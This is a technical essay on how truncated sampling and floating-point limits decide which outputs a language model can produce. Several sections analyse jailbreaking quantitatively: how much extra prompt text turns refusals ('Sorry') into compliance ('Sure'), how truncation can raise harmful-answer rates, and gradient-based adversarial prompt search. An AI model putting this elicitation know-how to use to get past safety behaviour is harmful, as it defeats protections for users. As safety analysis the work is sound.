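Truncation is supposed to remove nonsense. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that it can guarantee that every remaining token is valid, which in effect means that the token has nonzero probability under the true distribution of language. Nobody knows exactly what that distribution is, so they suggest the distribution behind Internet text as a stand-in.

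They assume that the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than δ, so it gives each token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. If a token is invalid, meaning its true probability is zero, the true probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1, and the model gives those tokens at least e^(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for the invalid token, so any cutoff at or above this value removes it.

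The proof is sound, but its assumption is very strong at the cutoffs people use. If the model can give a token half its true probability, the guarantee requires a cutoff of 0.5. For a cutoff of 0.0009, the model must give every token at least 99.91% of its true probability, which is hard to believe of any real model. Finlayson and colleagues derive a general bound on δ from the smallest probability the model gives to any token. In the five-token example, that bound leads to a cutoff of 0.99, which no token passes.

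The mixture picture gives a much lower cutoff than Finlayson and colleagues' theorem because it assumes that the noise is spread evenly, while the theorem also covers the case where all of the noise falls on a single token. In the earlier example, with 20% noise and 50,000 tokens, each token keeps at least 80% of its true probability, so the theorem gives a cutoff of 0.2. If the noise is spread evenly, a cutoff of 0.000004 is enough.

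A cutoff that removes every invalid token will usually remove valid ones too. If an invalid token C is more probable than a valid token D, any cutoff that removes C also removes D.

Finlayson and colleagues try to get around this by using the structure of the output layer. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a vector with far fewer entries, so it can't set every token's probability independently, and some errors are unavoidable. Their method keeps a token only if it has positive probability in every true distribution that could have led a well-trained model to the same output, within an assumed limit on the model's other errors. After the word "Taylor", the method kept some plausible tokens that GPT-2 XL gave low probability and dropped some implausible ones that it gave higher probability. The allowed tokens therefore don't have to be the most probable ones. Another rule, typical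 decoding, can even remove the single most probable token.

### How often people choose an excluded token

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary human writing these rules exclude. They ran 5,261 texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news reports through five open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At each position, they gave the model the preceding text, worked out the allowed set and checked whether it contained the writer's next token. The exclusion rate is the share of positions where it didn't.

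| Setting | Human tokens outside the allowed set |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 5 | 25.0% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

Most tokens in human-written text are easy to predict, with a median rank of 1 or 2 when a model orders tokens by probability. But the mean rank is between 50 and 155, so a minority of tokens rank very low.

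Across all the rules that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested, the share of human tokens excluded was close to the share of probability removed. This is expected when a model's probabilities match human writing. If the match were perfect, a rule that removed 8% of the probability would exclude 8% of human tokens. In a separate comparison, top-p 0.9 excluded 8.8% of human tokens and ε-sampling with ε = 0.0003 excluded 4.2%, though they allowed similar numbers of tokens on average (86 and 91).

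The excluded tokens are disproportionately those that carry meaning. In three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12.0% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

The study covers English passages of at most 256 tokens. Some of the texts were probably in the models' training data, which would make the rates too low for new writing. The rates also don't measure how often a chatbot's decoder blocks a good answer, because the human texts were continuations of books and articles, not replies in a conversation.

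### One excluded token removes the whole string

Under truncation, the probability of a string is still the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, but some of these can now be zero. If truncation excludes even one of the string's tokens at the position where it occurs, the whole string has probability zero for that prompt, even if every other token is nearly certain.

The longer a text is, the more likely it is therefore to be excluded. If each token had an independent 8% chance of exclusion, a human passage of 20 tokens would survive with a probability of about 19%, and one of 200 tokens with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. These estimates are rough because, as Garcés Arias and colleagues warn, exclusions may depend on each other. Still, most long human texts are probably impossible outputs under these settings if the prompt contains only their opening words.

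Truncation can still leave many possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, top-k with k = 50 allows only one in 10⁶⁰⁰ of all 200-token sequences, which is about 10³⁴⁰ sequences. A token excluded at one position may also be allowed at the next. If the five tokens in the example were different ways to start a reply and D was "Certainly", top-k with k = 2 would rule out every reply that begins with "Certainly" but might still allow "Yes, certainly".

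A behavior has probability zero only if the rule excludes every string that shows it. Excluding one token can be enough to rule out a particular password, unless the rule allows another tokenization of it. But the rule may still allow many paraphrases of a rude reply.

Truncation can also make a behavior more likely, because renormalization redistributes the removed probability among the surviving tokens. In the five-token example, top-k with k = 2 raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.71. If A starts a harmful answer and the other four tokens start refusals, the rule makes the harmful answer more likely. These rules remove tokens based only on their probabilities, unlike a deliberate mask that blocks chosen tokens.

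Someone who controls the decoder can search systematically for strings that remain possible after truncation, instead of relying on random sampling. Li and colleagues treat the possible outputs as a tree, where each allowed token is a branch and truncation prunes the rest. Their method first produces the greedy answer, then goes back to a position with an unused branch and continues greedily from there. Given enough time, it would list every string with positive probability and none that the rule has pruned, but at realistic lengths there are far too many strings to list.

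### Outputs that never end

The clearest theorem about truncation concerns the token that marks the end of the text. Suppose a model gives the same five probabilities at every step, and E is the end token. Sampling from the full softmax produces outputs that average about 100 tokens and end with probability 1. All four truncation settings above exclude E, so no output ever ends. Every complete output therefore has zero probability under the decoder, even though the model gives it positive probability.

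Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, prove that removing one or more of the lowest-ranked tokens at each step can keep a model's output from ever ending. They construct a network that always ranks the end marker last but gives it a probability above some positive bound. Plain sampling from this network stops with probability 1, because the chance of missing the end marker t times in a row goes to zero as t grows. A decoder that removes only the lowest-ranked token never stops, because that token is always the end marker.

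This proves that such a network exists, but ordinary trained models may not behave like it. So Welleck and colleagues also measured how often real models failed to finish within 1,500 tokens. A simple recurrent network, an older type of language model, failed to finish for about 12% of prompts with greedy decoding but always finished with plain sampling.

They also tested GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text, as did Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*.

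| GPT-2 experiment | Decoder | Length limit | Unfinished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues | Greedy | 500 tokens | 37.9% |
| Choi and colleagues | Greedy | 1,000 tokens | 27% |
| Choi and colleagues | Top-p, p = 0.2 | 1,000 tokens | 25% |
| Choi and colleagues | Top-p, p = 0.4 | 1,000 tokens | 14% |
| Choi and colleagues | Top-k, k = 2 or 4 | 1,000 tokens | 0% |

An output that is unfinished after 1,000 tokens might still end later, so these figures don't measure infinite outputs directly. The values of p are also far below the usual 0.9 or 0.95, and the problem shrinks as the allowed set grows. In practice, a length limit cuts off an endless output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, gives a maximum output of 128,000 tokens.

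The simplest fix is to include the end marker in the allowed set at every step. Welleck and colleagues prove that top-k and top-p then stop with probability 1 if the vectors inside the network stay bounded. They also designed a model in which the probability of the end marker rises toward 1 at every step. With GPT-2, this design left no outputs unfinished at 500 tokens, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3, which means the model predicted text less well.

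Choi and colleagues let the end marker's probability go up and down above a floor that slowly rises to 1. Their best version matched the perplexity of ordinary GPT-2, but greedy decoding still left 23% of outputs unfinished at 1,000 tokens. The floor in that version reaches one half only after about 69,000 tokens, while GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. The guarantee that every output eventually ends is correct but has little practical effect on a model with such a short context window.

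### Who chooses the settings?

People who run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can choose any truncation rule or turn truncation off. Many will simply keep the defaults. La Rosa checked several default temperatures in July 2026:

| Model or software | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, configuration file | 0.6 |
| llama.cpp | 0.8 |
| Mistral's instruct models, recommended value | 0.15 |
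| OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces for developers | 1.0 |

If the software applies temperature before top-p, a low default temperature makes top-p stricter. At Llama's default temperature of 0.6, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only A and B in the five-token example, instead of A, B and C. Software can also truncate by default. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that their library's default settings could remove more tokens than the rule they had chosen, so setting only a temperature doesn't guarantee that every token keeps a nonzero probability.

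Users of commercial models have less control. In its August 2025 *Release Notes* for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic told developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. OpenRouter ignores these settings for that model, but Anthropic's own interface returns an error for any value other than the default, according to a developer's blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 also no longer supports the three settings, according to a copy of OpenRouter's documentation.

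Whether developers can change the sampling settings on OpenAI's reasoning models depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that these models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when the effort is "none". OpenAI offers "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6 Astra, whose page lists effort levels from "low" to "max". If the same rule still applies, developers can change the sampling settings on Terra when the effort is "none", but can't change them on Astra.

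A provider that removes the top-k and nucleus settings from its interface may still truncate. It may sample from the full softmax or from a handful of tokens, and a user who never sees a rare token can't easily tell whether its probability is tiny or zero. Without the settings, the user can change which tokens are allowed only by changing the prompt.

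## Does truncated sampling put a behavior beyond the reach of prompts?

Truncated sampling usually doesn't put a behavior beyond the reach of prompts. A truncation rule determines which tokens to allow from their probabilities after the current prompt, so the allowed tokens change with the prompt. For example, "Certainly" may be impossible after a bare question but become the most probable token when the user adds three sentences before the question.

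Top-p sampling doesn't stop a prompt from eliciting an exact string if the prompt already makes that string likely enough. With p = 0.95, top-p removes tokens whose probabilities add up to at most 0.05, so it keeps every token with a probability above 0.05. If a prompt gives a string a probability of 0.06 under the full softmax, each token in the string has a conditional probability of at least 0.06, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. Top-p therefore keeps all of these tokens, and renormalization can only raise their probabilities. At the same temperature, the prompt elicits the string at least as often with truncation as without it.

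Truncation might therefore matter only when a prompt gives a string a probability below 0.05, or when a behavior consists of many strings that are each improbable.

### How much more prompt does truncation require?

A rough answer comes from the mixture used by Wolf and colleagues, in which a prompt shifts weight from a well-behaved part of the model to an ill-behaved part. Suppose every ill-behaved answer starts with "Sure" and every well-behaved answer with "Sorry". If the ill-behaved part has weight w after the prompt, "Sure" has probability w and "Sorry" has probability 1 − w.

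Let the log-odds of the ill-behaved part, which are the natural logarithm of w/(1 − w), start at −24 and rise by 10 with each sentence of the prompt, as in the earlier example of the mixture. Top-p with p = 0.95 allows only "Sorry" until the probability of "Sorry" falls below 0.95, which happens when w passes 0.05. The log-odds are then −2.94, so the prompt has to supply 21.06, or about 2.1 sentences. Greedy decoding switches to "Sure" when w passes 0.5. The log-odds are then 0, which takes 2.4 sentences. (The fractions assume that evidence builds up evenly within a sentence.)

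| Decoder | "Sure" becomes possible when w passes | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 0 | 0 |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.7 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Even greedy decoding, the strictest rule, requires only 2.4 sentences to produce "Sure". If each sentence added 0.1 instead of 10, top-p would require about 211 sentences and greedy decoding 240. Both prompts would be a hundred times longer, but the top-p prompt would still be 12% shorter.

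Truncation stops a user who relies on repeated sampling, but the user can get around it by making the prompt slightly longer. After two sentences w is 0.018, so a user who samples from the full softmax gets "Sure" about once in 56 tries, while one who samples with top-p 0.95 never gets it. Even under the full softmax, a user willing to try a thousand times needs about 1.8 sentences to have a 95% chance of seeing "Sure". With top-p, the prompt has to be only about 0.3 of a sentence longer.

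With a slightly longer prompt, truncation starts to help the attacker. Once w reaches 0.95, after about 2.7 sentences, top-p 0.95 removes "Sorry". After three sentences, sampling from the full softmax would still produce "Sorry" about once in 400 tries, while top-p sampling never would. Truncation can therefore either raise or lower a prompt's refusal rate.

The example assumes that all ill-behaved answers start with the same token. If the ill-behaved part spread its weight w evenly over 20 opening tokens, greedy decoding would choose one of them only when w/20 exceeded 1 − w. Reaching that point takes 2.7 sentences instead of 2.4.

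### When does this argument fail?

Wolf and colleagues likewise claim that their theorem's prompts work under greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, because the whole model converges to its ill-behaved part. They give no separate proof, and the claim also requires the ill-behaved part to stay bad after truncation. The theorem assumes only that this part is bad on average when someone samples from all of it, and the portion that truncation keeps could be harmless.

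Suppose that, after any prompt, the ill-behaved part writes "Have a nice day" with probability 0.2 and otherwise picks one of 1,000 insults, each with probability 0.0008 and each starting with a different token. The well-behaved part writes "Have a nice day" almost every time, and an insult only once in a trillion sentences. The ill-behaved part has an average score of −0.6, and the two parts differ by about 21.6 per sentence, so the theorem applies. A prompt of a few insults moves nearly all the weight to the ill-behaved part, so about 80% of sampled answers are rude.

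Greedy decoding still answers "Have a nice day" after every prompt, because no single insult ever has a probability above 0.0008. ε-sampling with ε = 0.0009 removes every insult for the same reason. In this model, both methods put rudeness beyond the reach of prompts, even though most of what the ill-behaved part writes is rude. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 does not, because it has to keep about 938 insults to reach a total probability of 0.95, and about 79% of its answers are rude.

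This model is artificial because its ill-behaved part doesn't depend on what the user asks for. A user of a real chatbot can often request one particular insult, which concentrates the probability on a few strings. The example still shows why a result about the full softmax doesn't automatically apply to a truncated decoder.

The argument also fails if the model has no ill-behaved part that a prompt can strengthen. The redrawing program from earlier chooses afresh between a rude and a polite source before every sentence, and its probability of choosing the rude one is 10⁻⁸ whatever the prompt. If each source has its own opening token, top-p sampling at 0.95 always removes the rude source's token. Sampling from the full softmax would produce a rude sentence about once in 100 million sentences, but truncated sampling never produces one.

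In intermediate cases, a prompt supplies some evidence, but the total levels off. If the log-odds start at −24 and no prompt can add more than 20, w never rises above 0.018. A user who samples from the full softmax can get "Sure" about once in 56 tries, but no prompt makes it possible under top-p 0.95. If prompts can add up to 22, w can reach 0.12, which is enough for top-p but not for greedy decoding. Truncation can therefore be a barrier for behaviors that prompts can raise only to a low probability. Whether a given behavior is like this depends on the weights and has to be tested.

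### Can a prompt make an unlikely token the greedy choice?

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested this directly with greedy decoding. They took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. Then they searched for a prompt of at most 10 tokens to put before the unchanged passage so that the target would be the model's next token.

They summarize the results with a measure called k-ε controllability. (This ε is a failure rate, unrelated to the ε in ε-sampling.) A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of passage-target pairs if at most a fraction ε of the pairs have no prompt of k or fewer tokens that produces the target. For instance, if prompts of up to 10 tokens succeed for 97% of the pairs, k is 10 and ε is 0.03.

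For prompts of up to three tokens, they used their own search method. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, which other researchers had used to find prompts that make chatbots give objectionable answers. This method uses the network's gradients to identify token swaps in the prompt that are likely to help, tests them and keeps the best.

The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. For Falcon-7b, the results with up to 10 prompt tokens were:

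| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the passage | 97.2% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | 89.4% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking, most to least likely | 46.4% |

Across all three models, the search reached the actual next token at least 97% of the time and the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. The 97% is less surprising, because a model often already ranks the next token in human writing first or second. The 75 most likely tokens are a harder test, because without a prompt, greedy decoding would choose only one of them.

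The evenly drawn targets are the most relevant to truncation. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, so before the search more than 99.9% of these targets rank outside the top 50, and top-k sampling with k = 50 would give them zero probability. For almost half of them, a prompt of 10 tokens or fewer moved the token into first place, where top-k, top-p, min-p and ε-sampling all keep it. A token in first place can still be unlikely to be sampled under the other rules, because its probability might be only a few percent if the distribution is spread widely.

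Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens that the search managed to make most likely, original rank had little to do with the prompt length needed. A token's very low probability after one prompt is therefore weak evidence about its probability after other prompts.

The search found no prompt for more than half of the evenly drawn targets, but such prompts may still exist. With 65,536 tokens there are about 10⁴⁸ prompts of 10 tokens, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, explains that the prompts a search finds give a lower bound on the set of reachable outputs. Known upper bounds cover only self-attention, which is one component of a transformer.

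These experiments also cover only single-token outputs, on models that are now several years old. Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work. Under greedy decoding, a model produces a given 200-token answer only if each token ranks first in its turn.

### Tests on whole answers

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer outputs. Its targets were measurable properties of a text, such as formality or average word length, which are closer to behaviors than to exact strings.

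In the main experiment, a user asks a model for a story at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. A separate program scores the story, and the model then gets feedback, written from a fixed template, that the story was too formal or too informal. This continues for five turns. A model counts as fully controllable if at least 90% of conversation openings can lead to every part of the scale, within a margin of 0.1.

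None of the three models tested (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) was fully controllable without worked examples in the first prompt. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole formality scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Larger Qwen models did better, but even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for stories of random formality. Other tasks were much easier, and Gemma3-4B was nearly perfect at producing a string of a requested length.

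Switching between greedy decoding and sampling didn't change the main trends. At least on these tasks, the model and the prompt's wording mattered more than the decoding method.

The failures are not evidence that no prompt would work. Cheng and colleagues checked that some input does produce the requested formality values, partly by finding solutions for 0 and 1 by hand. Their template prompts failed, but they didn't search for better ones the way Bhargava and colleagues did.

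Their statistical guarantee has a similar limit. They divide the possible results into N groups and draw m prompts at random from a chosen distribution. A group that comes up with probability at least p is missing from all m results with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one such group is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With 10 groups and p = 0.01, 528 draws bring this chance below 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover groups that come up less than 1% of the time. An attacker's prompt, found by searching among 10⁴⁸ possibilities, would almost never appear in such a sample.

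### Tokens that can never rank first

Some tokens cannot be elicited by any prompt under greedy decoding because of how the token vectors are arranged in the output layer. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call such tokens unargmaxable in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. In the basic case, from *Stolen Probability*, a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, so it lies inside their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

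They trace the problem to the softmax bottleneck, which limits the combinations of logits a model can produce because the final vector has far fewer entries than there are logits. For example, with four tokens and a final vector of two numbers, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the tokens can occur.

Suppose the final vector is a single number x, and five tokens have the vectors −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their logits are then −2x, −x, 0, x and 2x. Whenever x isn't zero, the middle token ranks third, so greedy decoding and top-k with k = 2 both exclude it. No prompt can elicit that token under either method unless the prompt makes x exactly zero.

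Top-p sampling doesn't necessarily put a behavior beyond the reach of prompts. At x = 0.1, the five probabilities lie between 0.16 and 0.24, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps all five tokens. The middle token has a probability of about 0.198, close to its maximum of 0.2.

Many output layers also add a fixed offset to each token's logit, which can change the result. With an offset of 1, the middle token ranks first whenever x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test that allows for offsets. It checks whether some final vector gives a token a higher logit than every other token. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so linear programming software can determine whether any vector satisfies them all. Because this test is slow, they first ran a quick search for a suitable vector and used the test only when the search failed.

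"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" looks for tokens that can never be a model's most probable choice, whatever the input. It reports none in seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, all from one group of 32 models with final vectors of 512 numbers. Most of these tokens were single characters or fragments of garbled text. Only two were stems of real words, one of them "erecti". The tokenizer usually splits words such as "erection" differently, so a model can still write them with other tokens.

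Large models are unlikely to have many unargmaxable tokens, because a token's vector is less likely to lie inside the convex hull of the others as the number of dimensions grows. In simulations by Grivas and colleagues, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens with random vectors would be expected to have no unargmaxable tokens once the vectors had more than about 30 dimensions. But trained vectors aren't random, and these tests predate current chatbots.

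The test also shows only that some final vector puts the token first. There may be no text that leads the network to such a vector, and Grivas and colleagues warn that some tokens may be hard to produce for this reason.

### Some combinations are harder than single tokens

The bottleneck also limits which tokens can be likely together. In the example with five tokens, either end token can rank first, but the two end tokens can never be the top two. Different prompts might therefore be able to make each of two tokens likely, even if no prompt can make both likely at once.

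In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose a target probability for every possible next token, then searched for a five-token prompt that would bring a model's probabilities as close to those targets as possible. They tested GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, Falcon-7B and Llama 3 8B. In some experiments the prompt had to consist of real tokens, while in others it could be any list of vectors, even ones that correspond to no text.

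The target distributions ranged from low entropy, with nearly all the probability on a few tokens, to high entropy, with almost equal probability on every token. Both extremes were easier to match than targets in between. At the same entropy, a target was easier to match if a few tokens had much higher probabilities than the rest. Distributions produced by a language model were also easier to match than artificial ones, even when they came from a different model.

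Randomly initialized networks showed the same pattern, so training isn't the cause. Wang and colleagues suspect the transformer architecture or the softmax but leave the question open. A failed search doesn't prove that a distribution is impossible, and their results sometimes depended heavily on the starting prompt.

These limits are less of an obstacle to eliciting an output than they may seem. Getting one particular token next only requires a distribution with most of its probability on that token, and such low-entropy distributions are the easy targets. Prompts made of arbitrary vectors matched them almost exactly, although prompts made of real tokens generally did worse. The harder targets matter more when a model has to choose among thousands of options with specified probabilities.

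### Under-trained tokens

A token can also be hard to produce because it rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. This can happen because developers usually build the vocabulary with a separate algorithm and a smaller collection of text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these tokens under-trained, and reserves "untrained" for tokens that clearly never occurred. People also call under-trained tokens glitch tokens. The paper's title refers to one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp", which became known for causing strange answers.

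The training loss explains why a model may be unlikely to write glitch tokens. At each position, it pushes up the logit of the token that comes next and pushes down all the others, so the logit of a token that never comes next is only ever pushed down. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that glitch tokens often have unusually short vectors. If a token's output vector is close to zero and the output layer adds no offset, its logit stays close to zero after every prompt, and it can rank first only when all the other logits are near zero or negative.

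In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Using greedy decoding, each model had to repeat the token's text, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one task for between 11.9% and 19.5% of its tokens. The evidence for newer commercial models is more anecdotal, and Tang and colleagues cite forum posts about such problems in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

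These percentages don't measure how many tokens the models can't produce. Between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting task, which many people would expect a language model to get wrong. A token that failed the repetition task did so with only one wording of the request, so another prompt might still elicit it.

Tang and colleagues then gave the models the same text split into different tokens. For example, the models had trouble with "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, when it was a single token, but gave the relevant answer when it was split differently. Of the tokens that had failed the repetition task, this method fixed 82% on average. The scoring compared only the visible text, not the tokens used to write it. So in most of these cases the model could write the text but had trouble reading the original token.

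An under-trained token therefore rarely makes a piece of text unreachable, and it is even less likely to rule out a behavior that many different texts can show. The most likely exceptions are rare characters and single bytes that can't be written with other tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the tokens that failed the tests had no alternative spelling made only of tokens that passed. If no prompt can make the model produce one of these tokens, a string that requires it may be unreachable under greedy decoding, even though the softmax gives that string a positive probability.

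## When does a positive probability become exactly zero in the computer?

A positive probability can become exactly zero when the computer evaluates the softmax or when it draws the token. The smallest probability that survives the draw is usually larger than the smallest that survives the softmax. With 32-bit random numbers, a token a billion times less likely than the top token may never be drawn, even if no truncation rule removes it.

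### The smallest number a format can hold

Computers store logits and probabilities as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in binary, with an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. The exponent has a lower limit, so every format has a smallest positive number. A positive result below half of that number rounds to zero, which programmers call underflow.

Most formats also include subnormal numbers, which are closer to zero than normal numbers but have fewer significant digits. They can be slow to process, so some systems replace them with zero, or "flush" them.

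*Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the limits of four common floating-point formats. The last two columns below give the values of x, calculated from those limits, at which exp(−x) becomes zero.

| Format | Smallest positive number | Zero beyond x of about | If subnormals are flushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 17.3 | 9.7 |
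| bfloat16 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 92.9 | 87.3 |
| float32 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 104 | 87.3 |
| float64 | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 745 | 708 |

Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 uses more of them for the exponent, so it can represent far smaller numbers, with about an eighth of the precision. Intel's specification for bfloat16 leaves out subnormals, so the 87.3 limit applies there.

### From logits to probabilities

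Software rarely computes the softmax directly from its formula, because exp(z) is too large for float32 once z passes about 88.7, and for float16 once z passes about 11. In a float16 test by Blanchard and colleagues, the direct calculation overflowed on 475 of 2,500 sets of logits.

The usual remedy is to subtract the highest logit from every logit before exponentiating. This doesn't change the exact probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. The top token then has a weight of exp(0) = 1, and a token whose logit is x lower has a weight of exp(−x).

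With the logits 5, 3, 0 and −10 from the four-token example, the gaps from the largest logit are 0, 2, 5 and 15. The last token's weight is exp(−15), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Float32 can represent this number, and so can float16, but only as a subnormal. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap becomes 150 and float32 rounds the weight to zero, even though the exact formula gives the token a positive probability at every positive temperature.

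Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of underflow harmless because the sum already contains a 1 and the missing term is far too small to affect it. The sum does stay accurate, but the underflow also gives the token a probability of exactly zero, so it can't be drawn.

Dividing by the sum can also cause underflow. If 50,000 tokens tie for the highest logit, the sum is 50,000. A token's probability then rounds to zero at a gap from the highest logit that is smaller by about 11.

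Whether a probability underflows depends on the number format the software uses for the softmax, which may differ from the format it uses for the rest of the network. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, computes the softmax in float32 on the standard path of its *topk_topp_sampler*. A model can therefore run in a 16-bit format without its probabilities underflowing at a gap of 17.

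Low precision earlier in the network changes the logits instead. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can move a logit by up to 0.0625, which changes the token's softmax weight by about 6%. Rounding can also make logits equal. The PyTorch version of vLLM's top-k removes only logits strictly below the k-th highest, so it can keep more than k tokens when several tie at that value.

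### Do gaps that large occur?

The logits in Blanchard and colleagues' test ranged from about −19 to 20, so two logits could differ by up to 39. That is enough for a probability to underflow to zero in float16, but far too little in float32. Their network recognized handwritten digits and had only ten possible outputs, so the test is weak evidence about language models.

Roush and colleagues counted how many tokens survived truncation, which gives a rough bound for language models. At temperature 2, top-p 0.9 kept about 90,000 tokens at the median step. Top-p stops adding tokens as soon as their total probability reaches 0.9, so the 90,000th token and everything below it had a combined probability above 0.1. If the vocabulary had 250,000 tokens, the 90,000th had a probability of at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. Its gap was then at most 14.3 at temperature 2, or 29 at temperature 1.

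A gap of 29 is far below 104, which suggests that float32 underflow isn't routine at temperature 1 for most of the vocabulary. But the bound doesn't cover the lowest-ranked tokens, so it doesn't rule out underflow for them. Text sampled at temperature 2 also tends to be a jumble, which may make a model's predictions flatter than usual.

Some models limit the gap between logits. Google's Gemma 2 passes each final logit z through 30 × tanh(z/30), a technique called soft-capping, which keeps the result between −30 and 30. At temperature 1, the gap therefore cannot exceed 60, and float32 can represent exp(−60), which is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. At temperature 0.5, the limit doubles to 120, so underflow is possible again.

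Temperature matters more than soft-capping at the settings people use. At 0.15, the value Mistral recommends for its instruct models, a token's probability underflows to zero in float32 if its original logit is 15.6 below the largest one.

### The random draw has a higher floor

After the softmax, the software still has to pick a token at random. One common method, the Gumbel-max trick, adds a random number to each logit and takes the token with the highest total. It computes each random number from a number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

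g = −log(−log u)

In exact arithmetic, this picks each token with its softmax probability. The noise g has no upper limit, so a token with a very low logit can still be picked if its noise is high enough.

In float32, the noise g has an upper limit. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the largest float32 number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which gives a maximum g of about 16.64. If u is always a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, its smallest positive value gives g ≈ −2.81. The noise can therefore make up a gap in log-probability of at most 16.64 + 2.81, or about 19.4. A token can never be chosen if its gap is larger than that, which means its probability is less than about 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ times the top token's.

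(The generator also mustn't return exactly 0. If it did, the top token's noise would be minus infinity about once in 17 million draws, and a token could then beat it however large the gap.)

Tokens start being sampled too rarely well before their probabilities fall to this floor. Zheng and colleagues derive a formula for the probabilities that result from capping the noise. It gives a rare token with softmax probability π an actual probability of roughly π × exp(−6 × 10⁻⁸/π).

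| Softmax probability | Share of its draws that the token keeps |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 94% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 55% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.3% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0007% |

The last token in the four-token example has a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so it should come up about once in 3.7 million samples. It would come up only about 80% as often, or about once in 4.7 million samples.

The documentation of JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, gives a matching figure. By default, its float32 sampler is biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷. The "high" setting lowers this limit to about 10⁻¹⁴ and roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. It also raises the largest possible noise value from about 16 to about 32, according to JAX's page on Gumbel noise.

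In effect, a 32-bit Gumbel sampler with no truncation rule is a min-p sampler with a fraction of about four in a billion. Lowering the temperature raises that fraction a lot, because the software divides the logits by the temperature before it adds the noise. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler can't draw tokens with less than 0.006% of the top token's original probability. At 0.15, the cutoff is about 5%.

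A prompt can raise a token's probability above this floor, as it can with other truncation rules. In the earlier example where "Sure" is the alternative to "Sorry", the log-odds of "Sure" start at −24 and rise by 10 with each sentence added to the prompt. With 32-bit Gumbel noise, "Sure" needs log-odds of about −19.4 to be sampled, so the user has to add about half a sentence.

### Other samplers have other floors

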